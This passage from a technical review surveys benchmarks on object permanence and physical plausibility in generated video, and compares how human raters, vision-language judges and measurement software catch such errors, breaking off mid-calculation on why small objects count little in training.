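WRBench has 25 kinds of scene, each with four versions of an event: an object moves to a new place, changes state (a person folds a blanket, for example), does both, or does neither. After the object comes back into view, an AI judge answers yes-or-no questions about its place and state. The scores are the average probabilities that the judge assigns to the correct answers.

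| Hidden event | Place after return | State after return |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.678 | 0.618 |
| Move only | 0.705 | 0.668 |
| Change of state only | 0.601 | 0.547 |
| Both | 0.641 | 0.603 |

Videos score worst when an object changes but stays in the same place. Lu and colleagues suggest that when an object moves, the model can fix its new position relative to the static background, but it has no such reference when the object changes in place. In one clip, someone knocks over a cup, but the cup is upright again when the camera returns. In another, a person should have sat down on a chair but is still standing, even though the picture is clean and the camera followed its path.

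The effect is statistically significant but smaller than these examples suggest. The score for state is only 0.618 even when the event involves neither a move nor a change, so much of the shortfall from 1 must have other causes, possibly including the judge's uncertainty. Objects that change in place also score lower for position while they are still visible, at 0.697 compared with 0.820 for events with neither a move nor a change, so hiding them does not explain the whole penalty. These results suggest that models handle changes of state badly in general, and that hiding the object probably makes this worse.

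A stored record of the scene doesn't help much. GEN3C, which keeps a 3D record, scores 0.711 for state when the object has moved and 0.559 when it has changed in place, the widest gap among the models for which Lu and colleagues list one. The record preserves where the surfaces were before the change. Lu and colleagues call this a "where-memory" and argue that models also need a "what-memory" that records what has happened. Larger models did no better on state. The 14-billion-parameter version of Wan-Fun 2.1 brought the object back more often than the 1.3-billion-parameter version, but scored slightly lower for state, 0.621 against 0.657.

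*World Observer* (2026) argues that STEVO-Bench, WRBench and MemoBench all rely on a vision-language model to judge whether a reappearance looks natural. Such a model can't verify where an object went while it was out of view. This is a serious problem when several things are moving, since a dog that trots out of the frame could plausibly return in many places. It matters less for a cup that should be lying on its side. *World Observer* also proposes a different kind of video model, which generates a panoramic video alongside the ordinary view. Anything that leaves the ordinary view still exists as pixels in the panorama, where its movement or change can continue.

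### A pedestrian behind a parked van

For example, a car may be approaching a parked van at 30 kilometres per hour when a pedestrian 30 metres ahead steps off the kerb just beyond the van and disappears behind it. At a walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, she takes about 1.4 seconds to cross the two metres to the van's outer edge. The car travels 12 metres in that time, so it is 18 metres away when she steps into its lane. That is enough distance to stop if the driving policy brakes promptly.

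Suppose an engineer tests the policy in a video world model, and the policy doesn't brake. If the model keeps the pedestrian walking while she is hidden, she comes out from behind the van and the car hits her, which exposes the fault. If the model loses her, the car drives past the van along an empty road. If the model has only scene memory, she is still standing at the kerb when the car passes. In the last two videos the policy appears safe, and each frame can look realistic.

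One such video proves little, since a real pedestrian might also stop behind the van and wait. The engineer would have to generate the scene many times and check how often the pedestrian steps out. A model that loses or freezes hidden people would show this too rarely, making the policy seem safer than it is.

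## Can people and AI judges spot the errors?

An engineer who generates the parked-van scene hundreds of times needs a way to find the faulty clips. Trained people who can slow the video down find faults in most clips of demanding scenes. Untrained viewers miss many of those faults, and AI judges miss more, although the judges improve when told what to look for.

### What trained experts found

The most detailed human check is *Physion-Eval*, by Zhang and colleagues, a different team from WROP's. They began with 2,486 real clips: 1,734 show a physical process from a third-person view, and 752 show kitchen work from a first-person view. They gave five video models the first frame and a caption of each clip, and the models generated 12,718 videos.

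Ninety experts with degrees in science or engineering then looked for glitches, meaning any visible breach of physical realism. Two experts labeled each video independently, and a senior expert settled their disagreements. For every glitch, they recorded its time to a tenth of a second, its category, its severity from 1 to 5 and a written explanation.

| Model | Third-person clips with a glitch | First-person clips with a glitch |
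|---|---|---|
| Kling 2.5 | 73.8% | 96.4% |
| Sora 2 | 79.2% | 96.6% |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 79.4% | 97.5% |
| Wan 2.2 | 90.3% | 83.5% |
| Hailuo 2.3 | 93.1% | 92.0% |
| All five | 83.3% | 93.5% |

Zhang and colleagues chose scenes where physics is on display, so these error rates don't apply to generated video in general. They kept clips with one clear process, such as cutting or pouring, and evened out the number of clips for each phenomenon. The same models did well on a sunset and a steadily burning flame, and would have scored much better on a collection of landscapes. A robot's work at a kitchen counter is more like the benchmark scenes than like a sunset. But robot world models also train on robot footage, which may have been scarce in the training data of these five general-purpose models, so the 93.5% doesn't directly apply to robot world models.

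The definition of a glitch is also broad, and a single glitch fails a clip even if it is barely noticeable. In both third-person and first-person clips, one of the most common categories was "temporal coherence breakdown", in which an object's texture or fine detail changes abruptly between frames. That is often closer to poor image quality than to an impossible event. The other leading category in first-person clips was violations of object permanence. Average severity was 3.10 for third-person clips and 3.32 for first-person clips, so many of the glitches were more than tiny flaws.

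### Untrained viewers against AI judges

In a separate test, 16 people with no training watched a mixture of real and generated clips, half of each. Every generated clip in the mixture contained a clear glitch. The viewers called each clip realistic or unrealistic, and Zhang and colleagues compared how often they accepted the two kinds:

$$J = \pi_R - \pi_G$$

Here $\pi_R$ is the share of real clips that viewers called realistic, and $\pi_G$ is the share of glitchy clips they called realistic. A perfect viewer scores 100 points and one who can't tell the difference scores 0.

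The untrained viewers scored 24.9 to 37.1 points on third-person clips and 48.4 to 61.8 on first-person ones, depending on the video model. The third-person scores don't fully support Zhang and colleagues' description of the glitches as readily detectable. If viewers accepted 95% of the real clips, a score of 25 would mean they also accepted 70% of the faulty ones.

AI models did worse. Of the ten that Zhang and colleagues tested, the best scored 19.1 points on third-person clips and 9.8 on first-person ones. Gemini 3.0 Pro missed 74.4% of the faulty third-person clips and 90.1% of the faulty first-person ones. It also wrongly flagged at least 6.5% of the real third-person clips, because no AI judge scored above 19.1, which means Gemini can have accepted at most 74.4 + 19.1 = 93.5% of them.

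Suppose those rates held for 1,000 rollouts, and a pedestrian vanishes in 50 of them. The judge would flag about 13 of those 50 and 62 of the 950 without errors. An engineer who looked only at the 75 flagged clips would find 13 errors and miss the other 37.

Neither of two obvious remedies helped much. When Gemini received ten frames per second instead of one, its score on third-person clips from Kling 2.5 fell from 13.7 to 8.1 points. Letting Claude Opus 4.5 reason at length before answering added about two points at most. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this reasoning happens in words and can't recover a detail the model missed in the picture.

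### From frames to a verdict

A vision-language judge works in three steps, and errors can enter at each one. Software picks frames from the clip, an image network turns them into codes, and a language model takes the codes and a question and outputs a verdict.

The judge that Gu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built for *PhyWorldBench* receives eight evenly spaced frames. In a five-second clip at 24 frames per second, these frames are about 17 frames, or 0.7 seconds, apart. A spoon that vanishes and returns within half a second may still appear in all eight.

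Even a model that receives the whole clip may not use all of it. In *PhysicalRealismBench-U*, researchers at the AI company Reka printed a random number on each of a video's 120 frames and asked models to read the numbers back. Gemini 3.1 Pro recovered 72% of them and Qwen3.5-plus none, though both read every number when they received the frames as separate images. Gemini's score on the video rose to 100% when the numbers ran in order, which suggests that it infers the numbers on frames it skipped. Skipping frames matters most for brief events. It matters less when an object vanishes, because the object usually stays gone and several later frames show its absence.

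### Comparing stills and expecting the usual

Missed frames can't explain all the errors, since extra frames didn't help in *Physion-Eval*. A judge also has to relate the frames it receives to one another. *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation*, which reported the Claude error with the liquid levels, tested 112 models on this ability. Its videos show coins being spread out, straws moved, playdough reshaped or liquid poured, and the models must say whether the number, length, size or volume stayed the same. Each of the 192 videos in which it stayed the same is paired with a similar video in which it changed. The models choose from three answers ("same" or one of two ways to differ), so random guessing would be right about 33% of the time.

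Six people answered 98% of a sample of the questions correctly, while the models scored from about 20% to 69%. When models had to get both twins in a pair right to earn credit, 82 of the 112 scored below 10%. Random guessing would score about 11%.

In the volume questions, the glasses can differ in shape, so a viewer has to follow the pour, but models tend to compare still views or give a default answer. On tasks where "the same" was correct, 62 models gave that answer about 60% of the time when they saw the video and 86% of the time when they saw blank images instead. The wording of the question was enough to suggest the answer, and seeing the video mostly led models away from it.

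One small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, gave more weight to the first frame when it wrongly answered "the same" than when it noticed the change. It was also more confident in those wrong answers than in its correct ones, so discarding low-confidence answers would not remove the errors. A bias toward "the same" is the harmful kind when checking generated video, because it lets through clips in which the amount of water increases during a pour. The study's best models date from 2025, and later ones may do better.

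*From Priors to Perception* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader version of the same problem. In one clip, dominoes topple although the rolling ball never touches them, and GPT-4o's answer describes the ball passing its energy to the dominoes. In another, the ball misses and the dominoes stay up, which is physically possible, but the model's answer describes the collision that usually happens. The second mistake is especially concerning in judges that decide whether a robot completed its task.

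The test has 168 pairs of closely matched clips, and a model must judge both clips correctly to get a pair right. GPT-4o got 31% of the pairs right and Gemini 2.5 Flash got 33%. Neither got any pairs right in the category where something appears or vanishes without cause, though that category has only about nine pairs. Training on 660 other pairs, with explanations that begin from what is visible, raised the scores of two small open models from 13–14% to 42% and 46%.

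More knowledge of physics may not help on its own. When Zhao and colleagues trained one of those models on written physics questions, it gave a more elaborate account of the collision that never happened. But when they showed it a single frame and asked where the objects were, it correctly reported the gap between the ball and the dominoes.

### The right verdict for the wrong reason

In one *Physion-Eval* clip, a piece of ice sprays water for no visible reason and then grows as it melts. Gemini 3.1 Pro instead reported a faulty shadow that isn't in the clip, and placed it at a time when neither error occurs. In another clip, a hydraulic press squeezes a cucumber into far more pulp than the cucumber could hold. Gemini 3.0 Pro missed the extra pulp. It marked all seven seconds as faulty and described frost that stays fixed while the surface beneath it bends.

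If a benchmark records only "realistic" or "unrealistic", answers like these count as correct, as would half of all random guesses. PhysicalRealismBench-U therefore also asks which object the error affects and in which frames it occurs. If a clip has four objects and the error occupies a sixth of its length, a judge that guesses everything has a 50% chance of answering "yes", but only about a 2% chance of also naming the right object and the right part of the clip ($\tfrac12 \times \tfrac14 \times \tfrac16$).

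Reka can check these details exactly, because its 1,300 videos come from a 3D simulator. They include 600 matched pairs, in which one version of a scene contains a single planted error, such as an object that disappears, passes through another or changes shape. In the other 100 videos, an object passes behind something and reappears normally, which tests for false alarms.

Each judge answers a question about every one of six error types for every video. At most one type is ever present, so a judge that always answered "no" would be right about 92% of the time. To avoid rewarding that, Reka uses a score called F1:

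$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

$TP$ is the number of errors the judge detects and locates correctly, $FP$ is the number of false alarms, and $FN$ is the number of misses. A judge that always answers "no" scores zero. GPT-5.5 achieved the best result, 60.1%, when given the frames as separate images. If false alarms and misses were equally common, this score would mean that it detected and correctly located about six errors in ten.

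Models often mistook an object vanishing near the edge of the picture for one leaving the scene, even when the object was standing still or moving too slowly to have reached the edge. When Reka supplied each object's position in every frame as text, several models improved sharply. Claude Opus 4.8's score on objects that start moving without a cause rose by 141%. The model could evidently reason about such motion but was failing to read it from the picture.

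Reka concludes that models that fail on such clean scenes can't be trusted to judge generated ones. That worry is reasonable, but the 60.1% can't be used to predict how well the models would judge generated clips. A generated clip may contain several errors at once, some much larger than the planted ones, along with smears that distract from them.

### Judges that people have checked

Some AI judges agree with people much better, and the wording of the question explains a good part of the difference. For *PhyWorldBench*, Gu and colleagues generated 12,600 videos with twelve models. Three paid raters per video voted on whether the requested objects, the event and the expected physical effects appeared. Pika 2.0 did best, with 26.2% of its videos passing every check. Newer generators have since replaced all twelve models.

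The researchers then used AUC to compare AI judges with the raters. AUC is the chance that a judge scores a randomly chosen good video above a randomly chosen bad one, so random guessing would score 50%.

| How the judge (GPT-o1) received the task | AUC for physics |
|---|---|
| Plain question | 61.6% |
| Describes the video first | 65.6% |
| Learns that the video is AI-generated | 73.6% |
| Both | 75.1% |

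Most of the gain came from the warning. Gu and colleagues suspect it helps because models train mainly on real footage and so assume that whatever a video shows really happened. The judge's false alarms on physically correct videos rose only from 17.2% to 18.6%, which suggests that the warning did not simply make it more suspicious of everything. Training GPT-4o on part of the human labels raised its AUC further, from 73.9% to 80.7%.

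This judge bases its verdict on the description from the first step, so it misses anything the description leaves out. It also tends to favor polished-looking videos and to give firm answers where human raters disagree.

Its questions about expected effects do catch one fault that a general question about realism would miss. Among 50 failed Pika videos, 34% showed a still or nearly still scene instead of the requested event. Nothing impossible happens in such a clip, but the glass that should have shattered stays intact.

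In *PhyGround*, Lin and colleagues trained a judge specifically for this task, PhyJudge-9B, on people's ratings of seven video models and tested it on an eighth, Veo 3.1. Its average scores differed from the human averages by 3.3%, compared with 13.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 16.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one clip, a teapot turns in front of a mirror. People rated its reflection 4.7 out of 5 and PhyJudge gave it 4, but Gemini gave it 1, with the explanation that the reflected spout pointed the wrong way.

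The questions also affected how close Gemini's average scores came to people's. Lin and colleagues gave judges a checklist for each law, with items such as "Does liquid appear from nowhere with no visible source?" Gemini's average score for fluids was 1.86 without the checklist and 3.29 with it, compared with a human average of 3.57. When Gemini was also asked to write out its reasoning, its average fell to 2.84.

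The 3.3% figure is less reassuring than it looks because it compares averages, and errors on single clips can cancel out, as with WorldModelBench's judge.

Human judgments are also an imperfect standard, because raters often disagree. When two of Lin and colleagues' raters compared the same two clips and neither called it a tie, they preferred the same clip 73% of the time. The researchers had already removed 107 of the 459 raters, many for giving nearly the same score to everything. With enough raters, these disagreements average out. When Lin and colleagues randomly split the remaining 352 raters in half, the two halves ranked the eight video models in almost the same order, with an average rank correlation of 0.93.

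### Results from October 2026

More recent work supports asking judges specific questions, but less firmly than its main results suggest. In *PhyMetric*, Meng, Cai and colleagues (2026) wrote eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sliced tomato separates, for each of 1,115 scenes. On a subset of 100 scenes, three judges gave the expected answer 63% to 74% of the time. When the researchers replaced every question with "Is this video physically plausible?", the figure fell to between 47% and 49%, about what guessing would give.

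Much of that fall probably comes from the scoring. The expected answer is "yes" to half the questions and "no" to the other half, so a judge that gives the same general answer every time will match half of them whatever the video shows. Agreement with people is a fairer test, and by that measure specific questions have a small and inconsistent advantage. GPT-5.4's correlation with human scores was 0.22 with specific questions and 0.12 with the general one, but Qwen3.5-9B's was 0.17 and 0.19. All of these correlations are weak (1 would be perfect agreement). Telling GPT-5.4 in advance what should happen in the scene raised its correlation to between 0.25 and 0.29.

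Other tests confirm that AI judges are better at ranking models than at scoring them. *WMEval* (2026) compared an AI judge with three people who didn't know which system had made each of the 126 videos. Their rankings of five systems were the same except that one neighboring pair was swapped. But the judge gave Matrix-Game 3.0 a score of 0.73 out of 1, while people gave it 0.51. These scores measure how well the scene matches the prompt, which is probably easier to judge than physics. For robot video, *RoboWorM* (2026) reports that current judges struggle significantly with both physics and consistency between camera views.

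*PhysicsLENS* (2026) shows that a judge can score well without assessing individual clips. Its evaluator combines the answers of ten vision-language models with signals measured from the video, and the researchers checked it against human labels on 439 videos. On one group of 119, it reached an AUC of 0.71 for physical plausibility. A rule that gave every clip from the same generator the same score reached 0.72. That rule wouldn't help an engineer compare a thousand rollouts from one model, because they would all get the same score. When the researchers compared only clips from the same generator, the evaluator still reached 0.67, which means it would rank a plausible clip above an implausible one about two times in three.

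## Can physics errors be measured instead of judged?

Physics errors can be measured to some extent. Software can outline the objects in a clip, calculate how they move and test the motion against a physical law, so nobody has to decide whether the clip looks right. This works fairly well for solid objects in simple, staged scenes but poorly for hidden objects. None of the main benchmarks measures the amount of matter.

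### From pixels to a number

Segmentation software, such as Meta's SAM 3, outlines each object in every frame, and a tracker links the outlines into a path across the picture. Both give results in pixels. Converting them to metres takes two more numbers, the object's distance from the camera, $Z$, and the camera's focal length in pixels, $f$. An object that is $w$ pixels wide has a real width of

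$$W = \frac{wZ}{f}$$

A ball 50 pixels wide, 2 metres from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, is 10 cm across. If it moves 40 pixels sideways between two frames, it has travelled 8 cm, or about 1.9 metres per second at 24 frames per second. If the estimated distance is 10% too large, the calculated size and speed are also 10% too large.

Distance is the hardest of these numbers to get because no real camera filmed a generated clip. Software can estimate depth from a single view, but the estimate often has an unknown scale and offset. *RigidBench* (2026), a test of solid objects in generated video, corrects this by fitting the estimate to the known depth in a computer-rendered version of the same scene.

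The last step is to compare the measurements with a law. The mismatch is called a residual. In a collision, for example, the total momentum (each object's mass times its velocity, added up) should stay the same. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PVBench*, a benchmark from October 2026, calculate

$$e = \frac{\lVert \mathbf{p} - \hat{\mathbf{p}} \rVert}{\lVert \mathbf{p} \rVert}$$

where $\mathbf{p}$ can be read as the total momentum before the collision and $\hat{\mathbf{p}}$ as the total after it. Suppose a ball rolling at 2 metres per second hits a ball twice as heavy that is standing still. With the lighter ball's mass as the unit, the momentum is $1 \times 2 = 2$. In the video, the light ball stops and the heavy one rolls away at 1.4 metres per second, so the momentum is now $2 \times 1.4 = 2.8$, and

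$$e = \frac{|2 - 2.8|}{2} = 0.4$$

Momentum increases by 40% in the video. A check on energy alone would miss this error, because kinetic energy only falls from 2.00 to 1.96.

PVBench converts residuals to a score from 1 to 5. A momentum residual below 0.3 gets 5 points, and one below 0.6 gets 4, so this collision would get 4 out of 5. If both balls stopped on contact, the residual would be 1.0 and the clip would still get 2 points. PVBench's designers set these thresholds by hand, so a score depends partly on how much error they chose to tolerate.

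### Twelve configurations, 25 physical properties

PVBench has 600 prompts, each in a text-only version and a version with a starting image. Chen and colleagues ran six models on both, which makes twelve configurations and about 7,200 videos. They scored 46 properties, of which 25 are physical. Software measures 17 of the physical ones, a vision-language judge scores four, and the other four use both methods.

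The table gives each model's scores out of 100, with the text-only result before the slash and the result with a starting image after it.

| Model | Following instructions | Motion and permanence | Mechanics and conservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.5 | 92.2 / 96.8 | 55.6 / 54.4 | 30.0 / 29.0 |
| MiniMax H3 | 88.0 / 92.8 | 51.5 / 50.7 | 25.3 / 20.1 |
| LingBot-Video | 72.8 / 80.2 | 51.1 / 60.7 | 22.5 / 26.8 |
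| Wan 2.2 | 73.1 / 88.6 | 52.9 / 52.6 | 20.5 / 23.6 |
| Wan 2.1 | 64.8 / 84.6 | 55.3 / 53.9 | 24.8 / 24.0 |
| SANA-Video 2.0 | 55.1 / 56.0 | 52.2 / 48.0 | 18.7 / 19.5 |

Scores for mechanics and conservation range from 18.7 to 30.0, even for models that follow instructions almost perfectly. The scale converts a rating of 1 to 0 and a rating of 5 to 100, so a score of 30 is an average rating of 2.2 out of 5. It doesn't mean that 70% of the clips break a physical law.

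Some of the low scores may also come from the measuring tools. All twelve configurations score between 1.00 and 1.19 out of 5 for speed of rotation, and between 2.90 and 3.10 for velocity and acceleration. Models of such different quality would be unlikely to perform so similarly. Chen and colleagues validated their scores against people's ratings, but that doesn't show what real footage would score.

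Measuring physical properties seems to work better than asking an AI model to judge them. The measured scores had a correlation of 0.84 with people's scores, compared with 0.14 for a vision-language model that rated the same properties directly. The model gave full marks 73.7% of the time.

### Object permanence and mass in PVBench

PVBench scores object permanence with a procedure described in its appendix, not a formula. SAM 3 outlines the objects, a second program reconstructs the depth of the scene, and a vision-language judge helps check whether an object that moves away and returns is still the same one. The procedure also checks that the object in front is nearer to the camera than the one it hides, and counts how often the tracker gives an object a new identity. A video scores high if objects keep their identities and their depth order is possible, but the appendix lists no thresholds.

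Over 15 clips, the permanence scores correlated only weakly with people's judgments, at 0.125, compared with 0.640 for momentum and 0.825 for energy. Fifteen clips are too few for a precise figure, but this result gives no reason to trust the permanence scores, such as the 4.69 out of 5 for LingBot-Video with a starting image.

The procedure also does not measure mass. PVBench's mechanics category covers conservation of momentum and energy, and for both, Chen and colleagues take the ratio of the masses from the prompt. If a ball swelled to twice its volume on impact, the calculation would still use its original mass.

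A separate score for "relative scale" comes closest to checking the amount of matter. It is based on the standard deviation of an object's measured size divided by the average size, and a ratio below 0.10 earns at least 4 out of 5 points. An object that grows steadily until its volume has doubled becomes only 26% longer in each direction. If "size" means length, its ratio is about 0.07, which earns 4 points. An object that grew to eight times its volume would have a ratio of about 0.19 and still earn 3.

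### Other measures named after mass or volume

Two other measures capture less than their names suggest. *What about gravity in video generation?* (2025) defines a "mass conservation residual" for training video models. It compares the visual features of a generated clip with those of a simulated one. An object scores well if its appearance stays the same, on the assumption that its mass is then constant too.

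*WMEval* measures "volume conservation" for liquid in a sealed bottle that a game engine tilts and shakes. If $A(t)$ is the area the liquid covers in the picture, the benchmark reports how much the area jitters and how fast it drifts:

$$\sigma_A = \frac{\sigma(A)}{\bar{A}}, \qquad \dot{A} = \frac{\text{slope}(A(t))}{\bar{A}}$$

Here $\bar{A}$ is the average area. Even in clean footage from the game engine, only 44% to 50% of the outlined region is liquid. The rest is glass, reflections and background seen through the bottle. WMEval therefore warns that the measure shows whether the area is stable but can't recover the volume. WMEval also excludes pouring and splashing, where generated video most obviously gains or loses liquid.

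### Principia: two objects in one video

*Principia* (Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of distance and scale by comparing two objects in the same clip. Suppose two blocks of the same material but different mass start sliding down identical ramps at the same time. Friction slows both equally, so they should reach the bottom together. A viewer can check this without knowing the length of the ramps, the mass of the blocks or the frame rate.

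For each test, the benchmark calculates two quantities, $F_1$ and $F_2$, that should be equal, and scores the clip as

$$S = 1 - \frac{|F_1 - F_2|}{|F_1| + |F_2|}$$

If the blocks arrive after 20 and 30 frames, the score is $1 - 10/50 = 0.8$. In slow motion they might arrive after 40 and 60 frames, but the score would be the same. Other tests use ratios. For example, two balls dropped from heights $h_1$ and $h_2$ should take times $t_1$ and $t_2$ to fall, where $h_1/h_2 = (t_1/t_2)^2$.

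Scoring needs no matching real video, but each test starts from an edited frame of a real experiment. Thozhiyoor and colleagues used 529 such scenes, covering eight phenomena, including bouncing, pendulums and springs. The best of six generators, Wan 2.2 with 14 billion parameters, averaged 0.419. Google's Gemini Omni Flash scored 0.409 and Veo 3.1 scored 0.379. All six score around 0.8 on VBench, a standard test of visual quality. The real recordings score between 0.88 and 1.00, depending on the phenomenon, so measurement error can't account for most of the gap between real and generated video.

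The average of 0.419 is hard to interpret because it probably includes many zeros. A clip with a score of 0.419 would have one quantity nearly four times the other, but a clip scores zero if its objects don't move in roughly the expected direction. In one clip from a small Cosmos 2.5 model, two balls hover in the air, and in another, two blocks stay still on their ramps. These are serious failures, but they differ from blocks that slide at the wrong relative speed.

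Comparing two objects can also miss errors that affect both equally. If both balls fell at half the normal acceleration, the relation would still hold and the clip would get a perfect score. Principia doesn't cover liquids or separate out clips where objects appear or vanish. The comparison could be extended to liquids by using a pour between two identical glasses.

### Physics-IQ: what really happened next

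A more direct test is to film a real event, give the model the beginning and compare its continuation with the rest of the recording. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) does this with 66 experiments, such as a row of falling dominoes with a rubber duck in the way. In its benchmark, Physics-IQ, the model is given up to three seconds of video, or only the last frame of that clip, and generates the next five seconds.

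The software doesn't identify objects. It marks every pixel whose brightness changes noticeably as "motion" and compares the marked regions in the real and generated clips, $M_{\text{real}}$ and $M_{\text{gen}}$:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|M_{\text{real}} \cap M_{\text{gen}}|}{|M_{\text{real}} \cup M_{\text{gen}}|}$$

Intersection over union is the overlap between two regions divided by the total area that either region covers. One version compares where motion happened at any time, another also compares when it happened, and a third compares how much motion there was. A fourth measure is the average squared difference in pixel values.

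Since real events vary from take to take, Motamed and colleagues filmed each one twice. The two takes overlap by 0.678 on the first measure, and the final score is scaled so that the agreement between takes equals 100. The best model in January 2025, Google's VideoPoet, scored 29.5. By June 2026, NVIDIA reported 43.8 for the largest Cosmos 3 model when it started from an image and 59.7 when it started from video.

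Motamed and colleagues call their measures proxies because none measures a physical quantity. An object that vanishes changes the brightness of its pixels, so the software counts the disappearance as motion. A physically possible continuation can also lose points because it differs from both takes. The scoring also penalizes camera cuts, which partly explains why OpenAI's original Sora scored only 10.0. *Physics-IQ Verified* (2026) improves the prompts and removes false motion from the marked regions. *StrucPhysVideo* (2026) reports that a model of the same name scored 45.5 on this version, the highest of 17 models in a September 2026 comparison.

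A frozen picture can also score well. In 19 of the 66 experiments, nothing moves for at least half of the real continuation. *What One Sample Cannot See* (2026) reports that in these scenes, a "video" that just repeats the starting frame scores within the normal range for the models tested. Several models also scored higher in these scenes when they used only two denoising steps, because this removed motion that shouldn't have been there. In the other 47 scenes, using two steps mostly lowered their scores.

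### WorldBench: one concept at a time

A row of falling dominoes tests gravity, collisions and friction together, so a low score doesn't show which one the model got wrong. *WorldBench* (Upadhyay, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead designs each scene around a single concept or physical constant.

To measure gravity, they filmed objects falling in front of a checkerboard. The board's known dimensions give the scale, and the objects stay at a fixed, measured distance from the camera, so no software has to estimate the depth. A curve fitted to each object's position over time gives its acceleration. On real footage of objects dropped straight down, this method gave 9.78 metres per second squared, with a standard deviation of 0.38, compared with the true value of 9.81.

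When NVIDIA's Cosmos 2 models continued the real clips, the average was 8.9 for the smaller model and 8.4 for the larger one. Single clips were often much further off than these averages, with standard deviations of 4.8 and 3.5, so an engineer who uses one rollout to predict when an object will land can't rely on the average. Models that start from a single image did worse on computer-rendered scenes, with averages of 5.8 for Kling 3.0, 1.2 for Runway Gen-4.5 and slightly below zero for CogVideoX. Upadhyay and colleagues point out that a single frame contains no information about motion. Some of these clips may also be in slow motion, which WorldBench counts as weak gravity but Principia does not.

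WorldBench tests object permanence with scenes such as a ball rolling behind columns. It compares the outlines of objects in the generated clip with the correct outlines, using the same overlap formula as Physics-IQ. On real footage, five Cosmos versions scored between 0.31 and 0.37 for permanence. The scores measure how closely the outlines match, not how often hidden objects reappear. A square object that comes back intact but half its width away from the right place scores 0.33, because the two outlines share half a square and together cover one and a half. A low score can mean that the object vanished, that it came back late or in the wrong place, or that the measuring software lost track of it.

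### Prediction error as a sign of surprise

Another approach measures how badly a video model predicts a clip, which requires neither outlines nor a correct answer. Some models, such as Meta's V-JEPA 2, learn from real footage to predict the codes of missing parts of a clip. If such a model has learned how the world normally behaves, it should find impossible events harder to predict. A large prediction error could then signal an impossible event, much as an infant's longer look does when a screen seems to swing through a box.

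Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, write the score for a clip $x$ from a model without action inputs as

$$S(x) = d\big(p(f_C(x)),\; f_T(x)\big)$$

Here $f_C$ encodes the part of the clip the model receives, and $f_T$ encodes the part it has to predict. The predictor $p$ predicts the codes that $f_T$ produces, and $d$ is the distance between the predicted and real codes.

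To test whether this score tracks physics, they rendered a ball falling toward either a solid platform or a hole. In the correct versions, the ball lands on the platform or falls through the hole. In the impossible versions, it falls through the platform or stops in midair over the hole, level with where the platform would be. V-JEPA 2's average error was larger when the ball stopped in both scenes, so a ball that fell through a solid platform caused less "surprise" than one that landed on it.

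A fixed alarm threshold did little better than guessing, with 53.9% accuracy when physically possible and impossible clips are weighted equally. It flagged about 69% of the possible clips, including every one where the ball landed properly on the platform. Even far fewer false alarms would make a detector unusable while a robot is working.

Other properties of a clip affect the error. In real-looking clips of physical interactions, shifting the color throughout the clip lowered it, while replacing the clip with a single repeated frame usually raised it. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) maps the error across the picture. In one pair of clips, the error was higher where the impossible event happened, but in another pair, three models had a larger error at that location in the possible clip. The suggested explanation is that the possible clip contained motion missing from the impossible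 one. If that is right, vanished objects are a particular problem, because an empty road is easier to predict than a pedestrian.

Prediction error can also fail to reveal a violation after a long gap. *IntPhys 2* (2025) describes a test in which the model must remember events that began almost 200 frames before a ball should reappear from behind a screen. V-JEPA's prediction error was no higher when the ball failed to reappear than when it did.

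Prediction error can still be useful. When Hristov and colleagues gave three action-conditioned models the wrong action for a clip, the error rose in all three. NVIDIA also used a reward from a world model to choose the best of several Cosmos 3 samples, which raised Cosmos 3's Physics-IQ score from 59.7 to 63.4 when generation started from video. Choosing between versions of the same scene is easier than setting one threshold for every scene.

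### When the instrument is wrong

Any measurement error can look like an error in the video. *WMEval* scores object permanence as the share of expected objects that its software detects, averaged over all frames. With five objects and 100 frames, there are 500 possible detections. If a vase vanishes for 20 frames, the score is 480 out of 500, or 96%. The score is the same if the vase stays in place but glare hides it from the software for 20 frames. *Memobench* similarly notes that a low reappearance score can mean that an object is absent, unrecognizable or blended into the background.

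Tracking software can also make the opposite mistake and miss a real error. If one of two identical cups vanishes and the tracker switches to the other, the software records an unbroken path.

Software settings and camera movement can change the results considerably. SAM 3 gives each detection a confidence value, and software has to ignore detections below some limit. When PVBench raised that limit from 0.10 to 0.50, the correlation with people's scores fell from 0.601 to 0.132. Thozhiyoor and colleagues added a 10% sideways pan to real recordings of two balls flying off a platform, and Principia's score fell from 1.00 to 0.42 although the physics was unchanged. The other seven tests were hardly affected.

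Leaving out clips that the software can't measure can make the weakest models look better, because the clips that are hardest to track often come from those models. WMEval reports its exclusions for this reason. It left out 15 of its 40 liquid clips because the tracker lost the liquid or the bottle was much too large or small.

Running the same software on real footage gives an estimate of its false alarms. Suppose it reports a disappearance in 4% of real clips, where nothing can vanish, and in 6% of generated ones. If it catches every real disappearance, the true rate $v$ in the generated clips satisfies

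$$v + 0.04\,(1 - v) = 0.06$$

which gives $v \approx 0.02$. Only about a third of the reported disappearances would then be real. The share could be smaller still, because generated clips are often blurrier than real ones and the tracker may lose more objects in them.

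## Why do video models make these errors, and does training remove them?

Researchers have four main explanations for these errors: small objects have little influence on training, models imitate similar clips, models keep no lasting record of hidden objects, and some of the instructions they receive are impossible. Each has some support, but none accounts for all the errors. Further training can remove particular errors, but the gains are most reliable in scenes that resemble the training clips.

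### Small objects count for little

Training reduces a squared error averaged over the whole picture, and most of the picture is background. Take the pedestrian beside the parked van, 30 metres from the car. If she is 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide, and the camera's focal length is 1,000 pixels, she covers about 57 by 17 pixels. In a frame of 1,280 by 720 pixels, her share is

$$s = \frac{57 \times 17}{1280 \times 720} \approx 0.001$$

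Suppose the squared error averages 0.01 across the frame when the model shows her correctly, and rises to 0.25 in her part of the picture when she vanishes. The average becomes

$$0.999 \times 0.01 + 0.001 \times 0.25 \approx 0.01024$$

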